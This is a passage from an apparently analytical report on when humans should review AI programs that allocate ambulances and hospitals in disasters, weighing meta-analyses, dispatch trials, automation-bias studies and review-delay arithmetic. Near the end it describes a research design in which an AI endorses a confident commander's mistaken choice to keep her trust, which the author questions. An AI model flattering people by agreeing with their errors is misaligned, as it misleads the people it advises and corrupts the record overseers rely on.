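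Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone (95% confidence interval for g, −0.39 to −0.07). They did better than people working without AI (g = +0.64).

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the two together outperformed either alone (g = +0.46), but when the AI did better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one set of experiments, which shared the same design, illustrate the difference. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

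Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, a commander is least able to spot the program's mistakes in the decisions where the program is better than she is. In these experiments, showing people explanations for the AI's suggestions or its confidence levels made no significant difference.

If the program is better than people at choosing hospitals, the Toronto ordering fits this pattern. The effect sizes are harder to compare, and they don't measure how many lives are at stake. In the 60-casualty incident, the program's help reduced mortality by 2.47 standard deviations compared with people alone, almost four times the average of 0.64. But an effect measured in standard deviations looks larger when participants' results are similar, as they tend to be when everyone manages the same kind of simulated incident.

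The average of −0.23 may also somewhat understate how well combinations perform. If people and an AI are equally good, one of them will still score higher in any given experiment, partly by luck. Comparing the combination with the higher scorer makes the combination look worse than it is. This matters little for the hotel reviews, where people and the AI were 18 percentage points apart, but more when their scores are close.

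The results also varied widely between experiments, and by the usual measure 97.7% of that variation reflected real differences rather than chance. Combinations did worse in tasks that involved choosing among given options (g = −0.27), as a commander does when she chooses a hospital. They seemed to do better in tasks such as writing or making images, though not significantly (g = +0.19). In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the experiments are weak evidence about other ways of dividing the work. In a wildfire experiment that divided the work differently, the ordering was the opposite of Toronto's.

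These findings are out of date, since even the newest of these systems is from mid-2023. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that the studies from 2022 and 2023, analysed on their own, already showed no overall gain or loss. They also ran two experiments, though with a 2023 version of GPT-4. In the first, people judged answers to difficult questions outside their expertise, knowing that the model was usually but not always right. Reading arguments for both possible answers helped them when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In the second, people checked the model's answers by searching online and became more confident even in the wrong ones.

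Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people and a language model together had done better than either alone. They think this was probably because the people knew things that the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. A commander might likewise know things that a program doesn't, such as that a patient has collapsed since the medic entered his code, or that the road to the trauma centre has flooded. The Toronto simulation gave participants little or no such knowledge, so it is a reasonable test of who chooses better from a complete and correct record, but a poor test of whether a commander is useful at a crash.

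### A program that sorts disaster reports

*Structured AI decision-making in disaster management* (Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025) reports that its program's decisions were 38.93% more accurate than those of people with disaster experience. The program didn't allocate resources, but it did use reinforcement learning, with a method called advantage actor–critic that, like PPO, makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected.

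The program had to label information in five steps. It determined whether a social media post with a picture was informative about a disaster, what kind of humanitarian issue another post concerned, and how much damage a third post, a satellite image and a drone image each showed. At each step, it could request a new item instead of answering. A correct answer added one point, a wrong one subtracted five, and a request subtracted one. Separate classifiers processed the posts and images, and the program received their scores for each possible label instead of the items themselves.

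The 61 human participants were 30 volunteers in disaster relief, 19 disaster victims and 12 people with a role in managing rescue or relief. Dcruz and colleagues recruited them through social media and personal contacts and gave them the same task on a website, without the classifiers' scores. No group worked with the program, so the study doesn't show whether people and AI would do better together.

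The program was right 88% of the time and people 63.34%, a difference of 24.66 percentage points, or 38.93% relative to people's score. A simple rule that always picked the label with the highest classifier score was right 82.01% of the time. About three quarters of the program's lead over people therefore came from the classifiers, and reinforcement learning added six points. The task offered little scope for reinforcement learning because each new item was drawn at random and a decision affected only whether there was a next step, whereas decisions in ambulance dispatch also affect what comes next.

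The labelling also gave the program an advantage. To simplify the categories, Dcruz and colleagues counted minor damage as "major damage" in satellite images but as "no damage" in drone images. Classifiers trained on these labels can learn this rule, but a person who has seen only a short tutorial will probably give minor damage the same label in both kinds of image and so get one of them wrong. Rescue and relief managers were right 65% of the time and victims 66%, which suggests that professional knowledge was of little help in the task.

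A second headline figure, that the program's accuracy was 60.94% more stable than the simple rule's, seems to come from comparing two different kinds of standard deviation. The rule's reported standard deviation, 0.384, is exactly what an accuracy of 82.01% implies when each answer is scored as right or wrong. On the same basis, the program's accuracy of 88% implies 0.325, but its reported figure is 0.15, which is about what results from first averaging the five answers in each scenario. If both standard deviations were calculated from single answers, the program's would be about 15% smaller than the rule's.

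The scores are also inconsistent. An accuracy of 88% fits the program's reported average of 1.4 points per scenario if wrong answers don't end the scenario, since 5 × (0.88 − 5 × 0.12) = 1.4. But Dcruz and colleagues also write that 1,736 of 1,809 scenarios earned the full five points, which would put the average far higher. It seems safe to conclude that the classifiers matched the dataset's labels more often than people did, but this is weak evidence about who should decide where an ambulance goes.

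### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison of decision quality should give people and the program the same information, including what the categories mean and what counts as a good result. But a service deciding whether to keep its commander in charge needs to know how the commander and the program would each perform with the information they would have on the day. The commander might see that a patient has turned grey, while the program might have up-to-date bed counts from 12 hospitals. A test for this purpose should include wrong severity codes and outdated bed counts about as often as they occur in practice. Leaving out these errors would make the human check look useless, and including too many would overstate its value.

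The incidents should be new to the program. *A reinforcement learning algorithm to optimize resource utilization in combat casualty care*, from December 2025, describes a program that allocated scarce fluids to bleeding casualties. On simulated cases that it had not seen in training, it restored more than twice as many casualties as the current standard of care. New cases from the same source as the training data are only a first step, because they can share that source's mistakes. According to the study, its synthetic data don't fully reproduce the complications of real bleeding. A harder test would use incidents that another team designed, with hospitals or injuries that were rare in training. It would also need many incidents, because having thirty people manage the same two shows how much people differ but gives little information about how much incidents differ.

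The comparison should also include a strong simple rule. In Toronto, the alternative to the program was a person searching through hospitals and their free resources, which is partly clerical work. A dashboard could instead list the hospitals that have everything a patient needs, nearest first, and assign patients with minor injuries to smaller hospitals. Or it could use a standard matching algorithm like the one Rautenstrauß and Schiffer combine with learning. If either saved nearly as many patients as the program, a service could get most of the benefit from a method that is much easier to explain to a patient's family.

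The standard for success should be independent of the reward and the program's designers. One option is a simulator that calculates a patient's condition from a model of the body built for another purpose. *Performance of Sieve versus SwissPre Prehospital Triage Algorithms*, a randomized comparison of two triage rules, used such a simulator. It models how the heart, lungs and brain affect one another after an injury, and emergency care experts had checked it beforehand. To score well, a program has to send the patient somewhere he can reach alive given his blood pressure, so matching a list of resources isn't enough. Experienced commanders could also judge the finished plans without knowing whether a person or a program made them.

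Finally, the study should report results for people alone, people with the program, and the program alone, with experts and trainees separate. Recchia and colleagues similarly argue that any method for checking an AI's answers should be tested against simply accepting them. For emergency allocation, that means comparing people with the program's help to the program alone. Comparing them only to people alone will usually make the program's help look good, as the average of +0.64 shows.

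A record of each decision can show what the person contributed, which totals can't. In *Bridging the experience gap*, a simulation study that ran in Guangdong from September 2025 to March 2026, junior anaesthetists first decided alone, then consulted a language model, and could then revise their decision. Five of the scenarios contained deliberately wrong advice. This design can show how often the advice corrected a mistake, how often it led someone to abandon a good decision, and how often people recognized that it was wrong. Making every decision twice takes time, so a study would also need runs in which participants see the suggestion immediately, as they would at a real crash.

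## Deciding whether a human check is worth the delay

A commander who reviews the program's choices will catch some of its mistakes. She will also replace some good choices with worse ones, and patients wait while she decides. To compare these effects, a service needs five quantities:

- p, the share of decisions that the policy gets wrong
- c, the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong decision
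- q, the chance that she spoils a right one
- L, the loss from a wrong allocation
- d, the loss from the delay that review adds

L and d need the same unit, for example the increase in a patient's risk of death.

Without review, the average loss per decision is pL. With review, the mistakes she misses cost p(1 − c)L, the good decisions she spoils cost (1 − p)qL, and the delay costs d. Review pays if these three add up to less than pL, which simplifies to

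p c L > (1 − p) q L + d

The left side is the harm that the reviewer prevents. The right side is the harm that she and the delay cause.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose c is 0.4, q is 0.03, and going to the wrong hospital raises a patient's risk of death by 20 percentage points, so L is 0.20.

| Share of decisions wrong (p) | Harm prevented | Harm from spoiled decisions | Left to pay for delay |
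|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.0040 | 0.95 × 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.0057 | −0.0017 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.0120 | 0.85 × 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.0051 | 0.0069 |

If the policy is wrong 5% of the time, review does more harm than good even if it takes no time. The reviewer is 13 times as likely to correct a wrong decision as to spoil a right one, but she sees 19 right decisions for every wrong one. With no delay, the benefit and harm of review are equal when the policy's error rate is q / (c + q), or about 7%, where c is the chance that she corrects a wrong decision and q is the chance that she spoils a right one. At an error rate of 15%, review lowers a patient's risk of death by 0.0069 before delay is counted. If each minute of waiting adds 0.003 to that risk, a delay of 2.3 minutes cancels the benefit.

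The test makes three simplifications. First, it uses the same L for mistakes corrected and mistakes introduced. A commander who mainly catches serious errors, such as sending a burned patient to a hospital without a burns unit, prevents more harm per correction than she causes by swapping one adequate hospital for another. The two kinds of mistake then need separate values of L. Second, the test treats decisions as separate, but moving patient 7 to the trauma centre may take a bed from patient 12, so L has to cover the effect on the whole plan. Third, it counts only harm to patients. A service might keep a reviewer for accountability even when the test favours removing her, but it should then know how much additional harm to patients to expect.

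### When cases queue for one reviewer

The delay includes the time a case spends waiting for the reviewer, which can be much longer than the review itself. Suppose that one reviewer takes an average of a minute per case, and that cases arrive at random at an average of 0.8 per minute. She can keep up, since she is busy only 80% of the time. But cases sometimes arrive close together, and the minutes she spent idle beforehand don't help her with the backlog. If she can complete s reviews per minute and a cases arrive per minute, the mean time from arrival to completed review is

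1 / (s − a) = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 minutes

Four of those five minutes are spent waiting in the queue. Each minute of delay loses 0.003, so the five minutes lose 0.015, more than twice the 0.0069 that review gained when the policy was wrong 15% of the time. A second reviewer sharing the same queue would cut the mean delay to about 1.2 minutes and the loss to 0.0036, making review worthwhile again. With a single reviewer, review would be worthwhile only if cases arrived no faster than about 0.57 per minute.

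The formula assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, that the reviewer takes them one at a time in order of arrival, and that the queue has run long enough for the average to settle. It also assumes exponentially distributed review times, so most reviews are short and a few are very long. If every review took exactly one minute, the mean would be 3 minutes, which is still too long in this example.

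A train crash doesn't fit these assumptions, because all 20 cases arrive at almost the same time. If each review takes exactly a minute, the average case waits 10.5 minutes for its review to finish and the last waits 20. Most of that waiting does no harm. Only six ambulances are at the scene, so review delays only the first six patients' departures, by an average of 3.5 minutes. The shortest round trip takes 16 minutes, so the commander can review the other 14 cases without holding up an ambulance. A service should therefore count in d only the time by which review delays a patient's departure.

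### Hurried experts

The evidence for c and q comes from other tasks. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half of the images they had a ten-second countdown, slightly shorter than the veto clock at the train crash. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a common DNA test.

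In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the experts switched from the side of the threshold they had chosen alone to the AI's side. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38. Rosbach and colleagues report the rate of automation bias as 7%, which is those 38 cases as a share of all assisted estimates. On this measure the AI's help did slightly more harm than good, although the experts' estimates were closer to the true percentage on average with its help.

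The 7% is a share of all the estimates, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so it doesn't estimate 1 − c, the share of the AI's mistakes that a reviewer lets through. If the AI had been on the wrong side in a fifth of the estimates (an invented figure), the 38 cases would be 34% of its mistakes. But experts who estimate the same image twice may give different answers even without AI. No group repeated the task unassisted, so some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency.

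Experts abandoned a correct judgement equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times in 280 in each condition. Their estimates in those cases were further from the truth under time pressure, by 28 percentage points instead of 19, but with so few cases and such a wide spread this could easily be chance. The evidence that they relied more on the AI under time pressure is better. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it), their average rose from 0.49 to 0.55.

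*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a longer analysis of the same experiment, found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. A related pathology study, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), also found that people relied on the AI more under time pressure, and that how far they followed it then depended less on whether its estimate was close to their own. This is worrying for a human check because a reviewer mostly notices a mistake when the proposal conflicts with her own view.

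Earlier studies of time pressure had mixed results. Rosbach and colleagues cite one in which people relied more on automation when they were short of time and another in which they relied on it less. They also cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical software raised the likelihood of a wrong decision by 26%. It seems reasonable to assume c falls when the reviewer has to hurry, but these studies don't show by how much. The pathologists had also formed their own opinion first. A commander who sees the program's proposal before she has thought about the patient may find it even harder to notice a mistake.

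### Alerts and risk scores in real emergencies

Several randomized trials have tested AI advice on real patients, and they show how busy professionals respond to advice that is often better than their own judgement. The systems tested predict, for example, whether a caller is describing a cardiac arrest or how ill a patient is. They don't use reinforcement learning or allocate ambulances or beds.

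*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes an early trial in Copenhagen between September 2018 and December 2019. A model estimated the chance of a cardiac arrest from the audio of emergency calls, updating its estimate every second. When the model flagged a suspected arrest, the software randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or withheld it. Dispatchers who saw an alert could ignore it or immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician.

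Over all the calls it processed, the model recognized 85.0% of cardiac arrests and the dispatchers recognized 77.5%. But the alerts made little difference. Among the 654 confirmed arrests in the main analysis, dispatchers recognized 93.1% with an alert and 90.5% without one, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.15). They were no faster with alerts either, though the model flagged the arrest about 20 seconds before they recognized it.

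If we treat each alert as the policy's decision and the dispatcher as its reviewer, the trial gives rough values for c and q. Dispatchers missed 22 of the 318 arrests for which the software displayed a correct alert, so q was about 7%, more than twice the illustrative 3%. The software also produced 4,283 false alerts, including those it kept hidden. In 1,519 of these calls (35%), the dispatcher sent less than the full response to a cardiac arrest. This puts c at about 0.35, although about half of these dispatchers had no alert to review.

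Using a single L for false alerts and missed arrests would be misleading here. More than four in five alerts were false, so if a false alert were as harmful as a missed arrest, review would clearly be worth the delay. According to Blomberg and colleagues, acting on every alert in both groups would have caught 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances, or about 28 for each additional arrest, increasing emergency dispatches by 2.7%. This may be a good trade on a quiet night, because patients in cardiac arrest have so little time, but it is less attractive when one of those ambulances is the only cover for the north of the city.

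A recent trial in Sweden comes closer to allocation. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied 1,245 situations in which an ambulance became free while at least two low-priority patients were waiting. In about half of them, chosen at random, the dispatcher's screen marked the patient with the highest risk score. The dispatcher then conferred with the nurses who had taken the calls before sending the ambulance. The researchers counted a choice as correct if the ambulance went to the patient who turned out to be sickest, as measured by a standard score based on vital signs such as pulse and temperature.

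Dispatchers chose correctly 68.3% of the time with the risk score and 62.5% without it, while picking at random would have been correct 55.7% of the time. The difference between having the score and not having it was barely significant (p = 0.047). Spangler and colleagues warn that changing only the random numbers used to fill in missing data can change whether it is significant.

Dispatchers followed the tool's recommendation in 80.9% of cases and overrode it in 19.1%. If they had always followed it, they would have been right 72.2% of the time, so their overrides apparently lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points. Given these figures, the overrides can have corrected a wrong recommendation in at most 7.6% of all cases and replaced a right one with a wrong decision in at most 11.5%. Since the tool was wrong in 27.8% of cases, c, the share of wrong recommendations that dispatchers corrected,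 was at most about 0.27, and q, the share of right recommendations that they spoiled, was between 0.05 and 0.16.

If a policy is wrong 28% of the time, the illustrative values of 0.4 and 0.03 make review look very worthwhile, but with values that fit the Swedish trial, review does more harm than good even before we count the delay. So a high error rate alone doesn't justify a human check, because the reviewer may find the same cases difficult. The dispatchers also had trouble telling good advice from bad. The tool showed whether its confidence was high or low, and its recommendations were right 78.5% of the time when confidence was high and 67.4% when it was low, but dispatchers followed them almost equally often (81.7% and 80.3%).

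This result warrants caution for two reasons. Spangler and colleagues chose the comparison with perfect compliance only after the trial. Also, before asking for a recommendation, dispatchers had to set aside cases in which the location or something at the scene should decide the choice, such as a patient lying outdoors in the cold. A person's knowledge is most useful in those cases, so the trial tested human review mainly where people had little to add.

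The risk score seems to have saved time. The median time from identifying the patients to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with it and 202 seconds without it. But a program acting alone would not need even those 96 seconds.

The MARS-ED trial in the Netherlands tested a score that predicts whether an emergency patient will die within 31 days. Seeing the score changed the treatment plan for only 1 of 644 patients, even though it predicted deaths better than doctors' intuition. For a randomly chosen patient who died and one who survived, the score gave the higher risk to the one who died 84% of the time, compared with 73% to 76% for doctors' answers to questions about their own intuition. *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED) study protocol* (van Dam, van Doorn and colleagues, 2024) describes the plan for the trial, which randomized 1,303 patients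 in Maastricht. The team published the results in *Nature Communications* in December 2025, and ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) summarizes them.

The doctors who kept their plans after seeing the score may have had no better option. A doctor who learns that a patient's risk of death is 20% rather than 10% still doesn't know which treatment would lower it, and the patient may already be on the way to a ward. The doctors also saw the score only after they had made a preliminary plan. The risk was higher than they expected in 26.6% of cases. The count of changed plans comes from the doctors' own questionnaires, according to the trial's registry entry on Syfrah, a website that republishes trial records.

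Changing decisions doesn't guarantee better results. The European Society of Cardiology reported that in a large trial in South Australian emergency departments, AI advice on suspected heart conditions influenced doctors' decisions but did not improve patients' outcomes. Someone choosing a reviewer for an allocation policy should therefore look at the outcomes of the reviewer's overrides, because their frequency is weak evidence of whether the reviewer helps.

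### When advice helps, harms or should replace the person

A mathematical model offers one explanation for these differences. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, split the benefit of showing someone an AI's recommendation into two parts:

benefit = value of the AI's new information − loss from using it badly

The first part depends on what the person already knows. In an example from the paper, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. If the doctor flags a patient before anyone consults the AI, the chance that the patient has the disease is 6.5%. If the AI then flags the patient too, using independent evidence, the chance rises to 83.1%.

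But suppose both relied entirely on the same blurred X-ray. Then the AI's agreement adds no information, and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats that agreement as independent confirmation will be far too confident. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect and build their main results on it.

In the model, the person and the AI each combine many small pieces of evidence to estimate an unknown quantity, and the loss is the average squared error. Precision measures how informative a source is (it is 1 divided by the variance of its error). Let b be the precision of the background knowledge, h that of the person's evidence and a that of the AI's. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The average losses are:

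Person alone: 1 / (b + h)

AI alone: 1 / (b + a)

Person with AI: 1 / T + 2λa / T², where T = b + h + a

The term 2λa / T² is the price of overlap. It is zero if the AI's evidence is entirely new to the person. Setting b and h to 1 and the overlap to 0.6 gives these results for a weak, a medium and a strong AI:

| Precision of the AI's evidence (a) | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Best |
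|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | Person alone |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | Person with AI |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | AI alone |

The weak AI makes the person's decisions slightly worse, because she counts evidence twice and learns little new. The medium one helps her do better than either could alone. With the strong one, she still does better than without it, but worse than if she had left the decision to the AI. In this example, the AI starts to improve her decisions at a precision of 0.4, and leaving the decision to it becomes the better choice at about 1.2.

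When the overlap is below one half, adding an AI of any strength improves on the person alone, though a strong enough AI should still replace her. When the overlap is above a higher limit, 0.75 in this example, the two together are never the best choice, and the service should use whichever is better alone. This fits the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people made the results worse on tasks where the AI was better by itself.

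Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. A person who combined the evidence perfectly would always add something, so the only reason to remove a person is that people combine it imperfectly. In their model, however, the AI's precision is limited by the evidence available to it, so it may not become precise enough to replace the person if much of the important evidence never reaches it.

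At the train crash, c depends largely on where the commander gets her information. If she sits in a control room and reads the same severity codes and bed counts that the program uses, the overlap is close to 1. If a wrong code causes the program to err, it will mislead her too, so c will be low. If she is standing beside the patients, she has information that the program lacks, and c may be much higher.

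The model leaves out time. With the medium AI, the person and the AI together beat either alone by only 0.033, so any delay that reduces performance by more than this would cancel the advantage. The model also assumes that the person knows exactly how precise each source is and makes only the one mistake. Neither the Copenhagen dispatchers nor the Maastricht doctors behaved like this. They seem to have given good advice too little weight, a kind of mistake that the model leaves to future research.

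### The error rate in rare events

A service can estimate c and q by inserting deliberate mistakes into exercises. The share of wrong decisions, p, is harder to estimate because it depends on the kind of incident. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the policy is wrong 3% of the time in familiar conditions and 60% of the time in unusual ones, such as when a bridge it relies on is closed. If 2% of decisions are made in unusual conditions, the overall error rate is about 4%. This is below the 7% threshold, so the service would drop the human check.

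Under the unusual conditions, however, review prevents 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.048 and causes only 0.4 × 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.0024. The difference would justify a delay of 15 minutes. The service could apply the test separately to unusual incidents, but it would need the system's error rate on them, and it has seen very few.

Even a perfect record can't quickly show that a policy's error rate is low. If a policy has made n independent decisions without a mistake, we can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is under 7% in unusual conditions would take 43 correct decisions in those conditions. Twenty casualties from one crash don't count as 20 independent decisions, because a single wrong bed count can send several of them to the wrong hospital. Running more simulated incidents won't show how the policy handles a bridge closure if the simulator doesn't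 include one.

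## Choosing how to divide control

A service can have people review some decisions rather than all or none. The main arrangements differ in who makes the decision, what the person sees, how long patients wait, and which mistakes get through.

| Arrangement | Who chooses | What the person sees | Cost in time | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The person, for every patient | One proposal | A full review each time | She approves without checking, or replaces a good choice |
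| Shortlist | The person, from options the AI permits | A few options | A choice each time, probably a quicker one | The right option is not on the list |
| Switching | The person or the AI, depending on the situation | Only the cases handed to her | None until a handover | She takes over without knowing what has happened so far |
| Matched delegation | The AI, once the person has agreed to it | Examples of its decisions, beforehand | Preparation, but nothing per patient | The AI copies a priority that the service would reject |
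| Timed veto | The AI, unless the person stops it | Each proposal and a clock | Up to the length of the clock | Several clocks run out at once |
| Limits set in advance | The AI, within the limits | Cases in which no permitted option is left | None in ordinary cases | Wrong data make a bad choice look permitted |

### Approving plans or watching them

*In-the-loop or on-the-loop?* (Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2017) compared human approval with mere supervision in a disaster game. Players ran around a university campus as medics, soldiers, firefighters and transporters, rescuing targets from an imaginary radioactive cloud. A planning program, which did not use reinforcement learning, paired the players and gave each pair a target. In one version, it sent instructions straight to the players while a headquarters team watched. In the other, headquarters had to approve each plan and could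 edit it first.

Players completed 21 of 51 assignments when the program instructed them directly and 28 of 39 when headquarters approved the plans. But the share of targets they rescued was almost the same, at 71.8% and 70%. The approval games apparently had 20 targets each instead of 16, so the approval step didn't obviously slow the players down. It is hard to conclude more because each version had only two games, and the approval games had different players and a better interface.

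The difference arose partly because the program's model of the game left out the trouble of abandoning a task and finding a new partner. Players followed 91% of the program's direct instructions when these kept an existing pair together, but only 22% when they interrupted a task. Supervisors are also a poor safeguard if they can see a mistake but have no effective way to correct it. In the approval version, headquarters could tell the program to leave a pair alone. In the other version, headquarters could object only by text message, and players carried out only 5 of its 16 instructions.

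Headquarters also made mistakes. In one game it replaced three of the program's first four assignments so that players would fetch the farthest targets first. Only one of the three replacements succeeded, and two players "died" in the cloud. At other times it approved plans quickly, without discussion, and let through regroupings it could have prevented.

### Giving the person a shortlist

In the wildfire experiment that reversed Toronto's ordering, the AI narrowed the options and a person chose from those left. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16,000 games played by 1,600 people recruited online. Each game shows a forest of 100 tiles, some burning. On each turn the player puts out one burning tile, and the fire may then spread from the others. The score is the number of healthy tiles left at the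 end.

The AI was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the total future reward of each available action. The software rescaled these estimates to run from 0 to 1. It then put an action on the shortlist, or action set, if

score + W ≥ best score − ε

The parameter ε (epsilon) sets how far an action can score below the best one and still be available. The player can choose any burning tile when ε is 1, but little beyond the tile the network scores highest when ε is 0. W is a small random boost, usually 0.01 or less, which makes the results change gradually with ε.

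Suppose a network scores the four hospitals for one patient at the train crash (the scores are invented), and ε is 0.12. Ignoring W, a hospital needs a rescaled score of at least 0.88.

| Hospital | Score | Rescaled score | On the shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma centre | 450 | 1.00 | Yes |
| General hospital | 430 | 0.90 | Yes |
| First smaller hospital | 400 | 0.75 | No |
| Second smaller hospital | 250 | 0.00 | No |

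The commander chooses between the trauma centre and the general hospital. She might know that the road to one of them is blocked. She can't send the patient anywhere that the network scores much lower.

If rescaling covers only the options available at that moment, as seems likely, a change in one hospital's score can put another on the shortlist. For example, if the second smaller hospital lost power and its score fell to −550, the first smaller hospital's rescaled score would rise from 0.75 to 0.95, and it would join the shortlist even though its own condition hadn't changed. With only two hospitals, the rescaled scores would always be 1 and 0 unless they were tied, so the commander would have no real choice.

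The best value of ε depends on how good the person and the network are. Straitouri and colleagues looked for it with a bandit algorithm, which tries different settings and concentrates on those that work best. Theirs divides the range from 0 to 1 in half and tests the middle of each half over several games. It drops any interval whose average result is clearly worse than the best, halves the rest and repeats with more games per interval. They tried it on results from the games people had played, and one run they describe was allowed up to 30,000 games. Ambulance services don't have that many major incidents, so they would have to tune ε in exercises or simulations.

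The best values of ε lay between about 0.08 and 0.12. At the best setting, players with the shortlist did 29.65% better than people who chose freely and 2.31% better than the network alone. The reward is roughly minus the number of tiles lost, so if people choosing freely lost 30 tiles (an invented figure), players with the shortlist would lose about 21.1 and the network alone about 21.6. Nearly all the improvement over people choosing freely therefore came from the network, and the players contributed about half a tile in this example. Even that may be slightly too high, since the researchers seem to have picked the best range of ε from the same games they used for the comparison.

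Still, the players and the AI did better together than either did alone, even though the AI was much better than the players. The shortlist kept players from making bad mistakes and left them the close calls, so they didn't have to judge when to trust the AI. In principle, a well-chosen ε can't do worse on average than either alone, because the two ends of its range roughly reproduce the AI alone and the person alone. This holds only for people and conditions like those used to tune ε.

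The game moves in turns, so the fire doesn't spread while the player is thinking, and the experiment can't show whether choosing from a shortlist is quick enough when a patient is waiting. The players were not firefighters, and the network had trained on the same game. At a real crash, a missing burns record could push the right hospital off the list. The commander could still choose that hospital under ordinary approval, but a strict shortlist would prevent her. A button for "another hospital" would let her choose it, but would also let her make the mistakes that the shortlist prevents. The experiment didn't test that version. Straitouri and colleagues describe the game as a toy and say that high-stakes uses would need safety and fairness built into the method.

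### Advice that people follow only sometimes

If the commander keeps the right to refuse, as in the accept-or-decline design in Toronto, the service can still change what the program recommends. Most programs recommend the plan that would be best if she followed all of it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, show that if she follows only part of such a plan, she can end up worse off than with no program.

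They describe what she does as a mixture:

actual policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × usual practice

Here θ (theta) is the adherence level, the share of the time that she follows the recommendation. We might expect the result to lie somewhere between those of the two policies. In one of their examples, usual practice earns 0.50 and the recommended policy 0.55, but the mixture earns

0.50 + θ × (θ − 0.95)

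If she follows the advice half the time, she earns 0.275. If she follows it 90% of the time, she earns 0.455, which is still less than she would earn by ignoring the program. If she followed it 81% of the time, as the dispatchers in the Swedish trial did, she would earn about 0.39.

This happens because the recommended plan leads to a situation that her usual practice avoids and handles badly. At the crash, she might usually keep the general hospital's only theatre free for the most urgent patient. The program recommends using it at once for another patient and sending the urgent patient to the trauma centre later. Either plan works if she follows it throughout, but if she accepts the program's first step and then falls back on her habit, the urgent patient arrives at an occupied theatre.

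The remedy is to include θ when computing the advice. In the example, the program should recommend her usual practice whenever adherence is below 95%, withholding the plan it rates best because she probably won't complete it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest calculating how a program would perform at a range of adherence levels before deploying it. A service could do this in the simulator used to train the policy.

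A field study of Alibaba's warehouses, where software recommends a box size for each order, offers some support for adjusting advice in this way. When the software changed its recommendation for orders on which workers seemed likely to overrule it, overruling fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. But choosing a box is a single step, so the study doesn't test the danger of people following only part of a plan.

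The basic model also treats refusals as random, although a commander may refuse because she has information the program lacks. Partial adherence can even help: in a second version of the example, a mixture of the two policies performs better than either alone, which is possible only because neither was the best available.

### Advice people trust and advice that corrects them

Adherence also depends on the advice itself. People tend to lose trust in an AI that contradicts them when they feel sure, and they may then ignore it when they need it. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) models this with a person who always follows her own judgement when she is confident. When she is unsure, she follows the AI with a probability equal to the share of her confident decisions on which it agreed with her.

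Suppose, with invented numbers, that a commander is wrong in 20% of her confident decisions and 40% of her unsure ones, and that the AI is wrong in 10% of the unsure ones. If the AI is always right where she is confident, it contradicts her in 20% of those cases. She ignores the corrections, and she follows its advice in only 80% of the unsure cases. Her error rate there is

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%

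If the AI instead repeated her own opinion whenever she was confident, she would trust it fully and be wrong in only 10% of the cases where she was unsure. She would make the same mistakes as before when she was confident, because she wasn't going to listen to the AI in those cases anyway.

Amin, Yin and Khanna show that a single AI generally can't be best at both keeping a person's trust and correcting them. They therefore train two, one to agree with people and one to correct them, and use a routing rule that chooses which AI's advice to display without needing to know how confident the person is. On an image-recognition benchmark built from people's recorded accuracy and confidence, this raised accuracy by up to 9% over a standard AI and by up to 6% over a single AI trained to improve the joint result of person and AI. The benchmark didn't involve emergencies, and it can't show how commanders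 would react to such a program over months of use.

I would be uneasy about this at a crash, one might say, and with good reason.

The program would endorse sending a burned patient to a hospital without a burns unit because the commander seemed sure of the decision. In the model, this endorsement does no harm, but if disagreeing with her made her reconsider even one time in ten, correcting her would have a benefit that the model omits. The log would also record that the program agreed with her mistake.

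### Letting the system decide who acts

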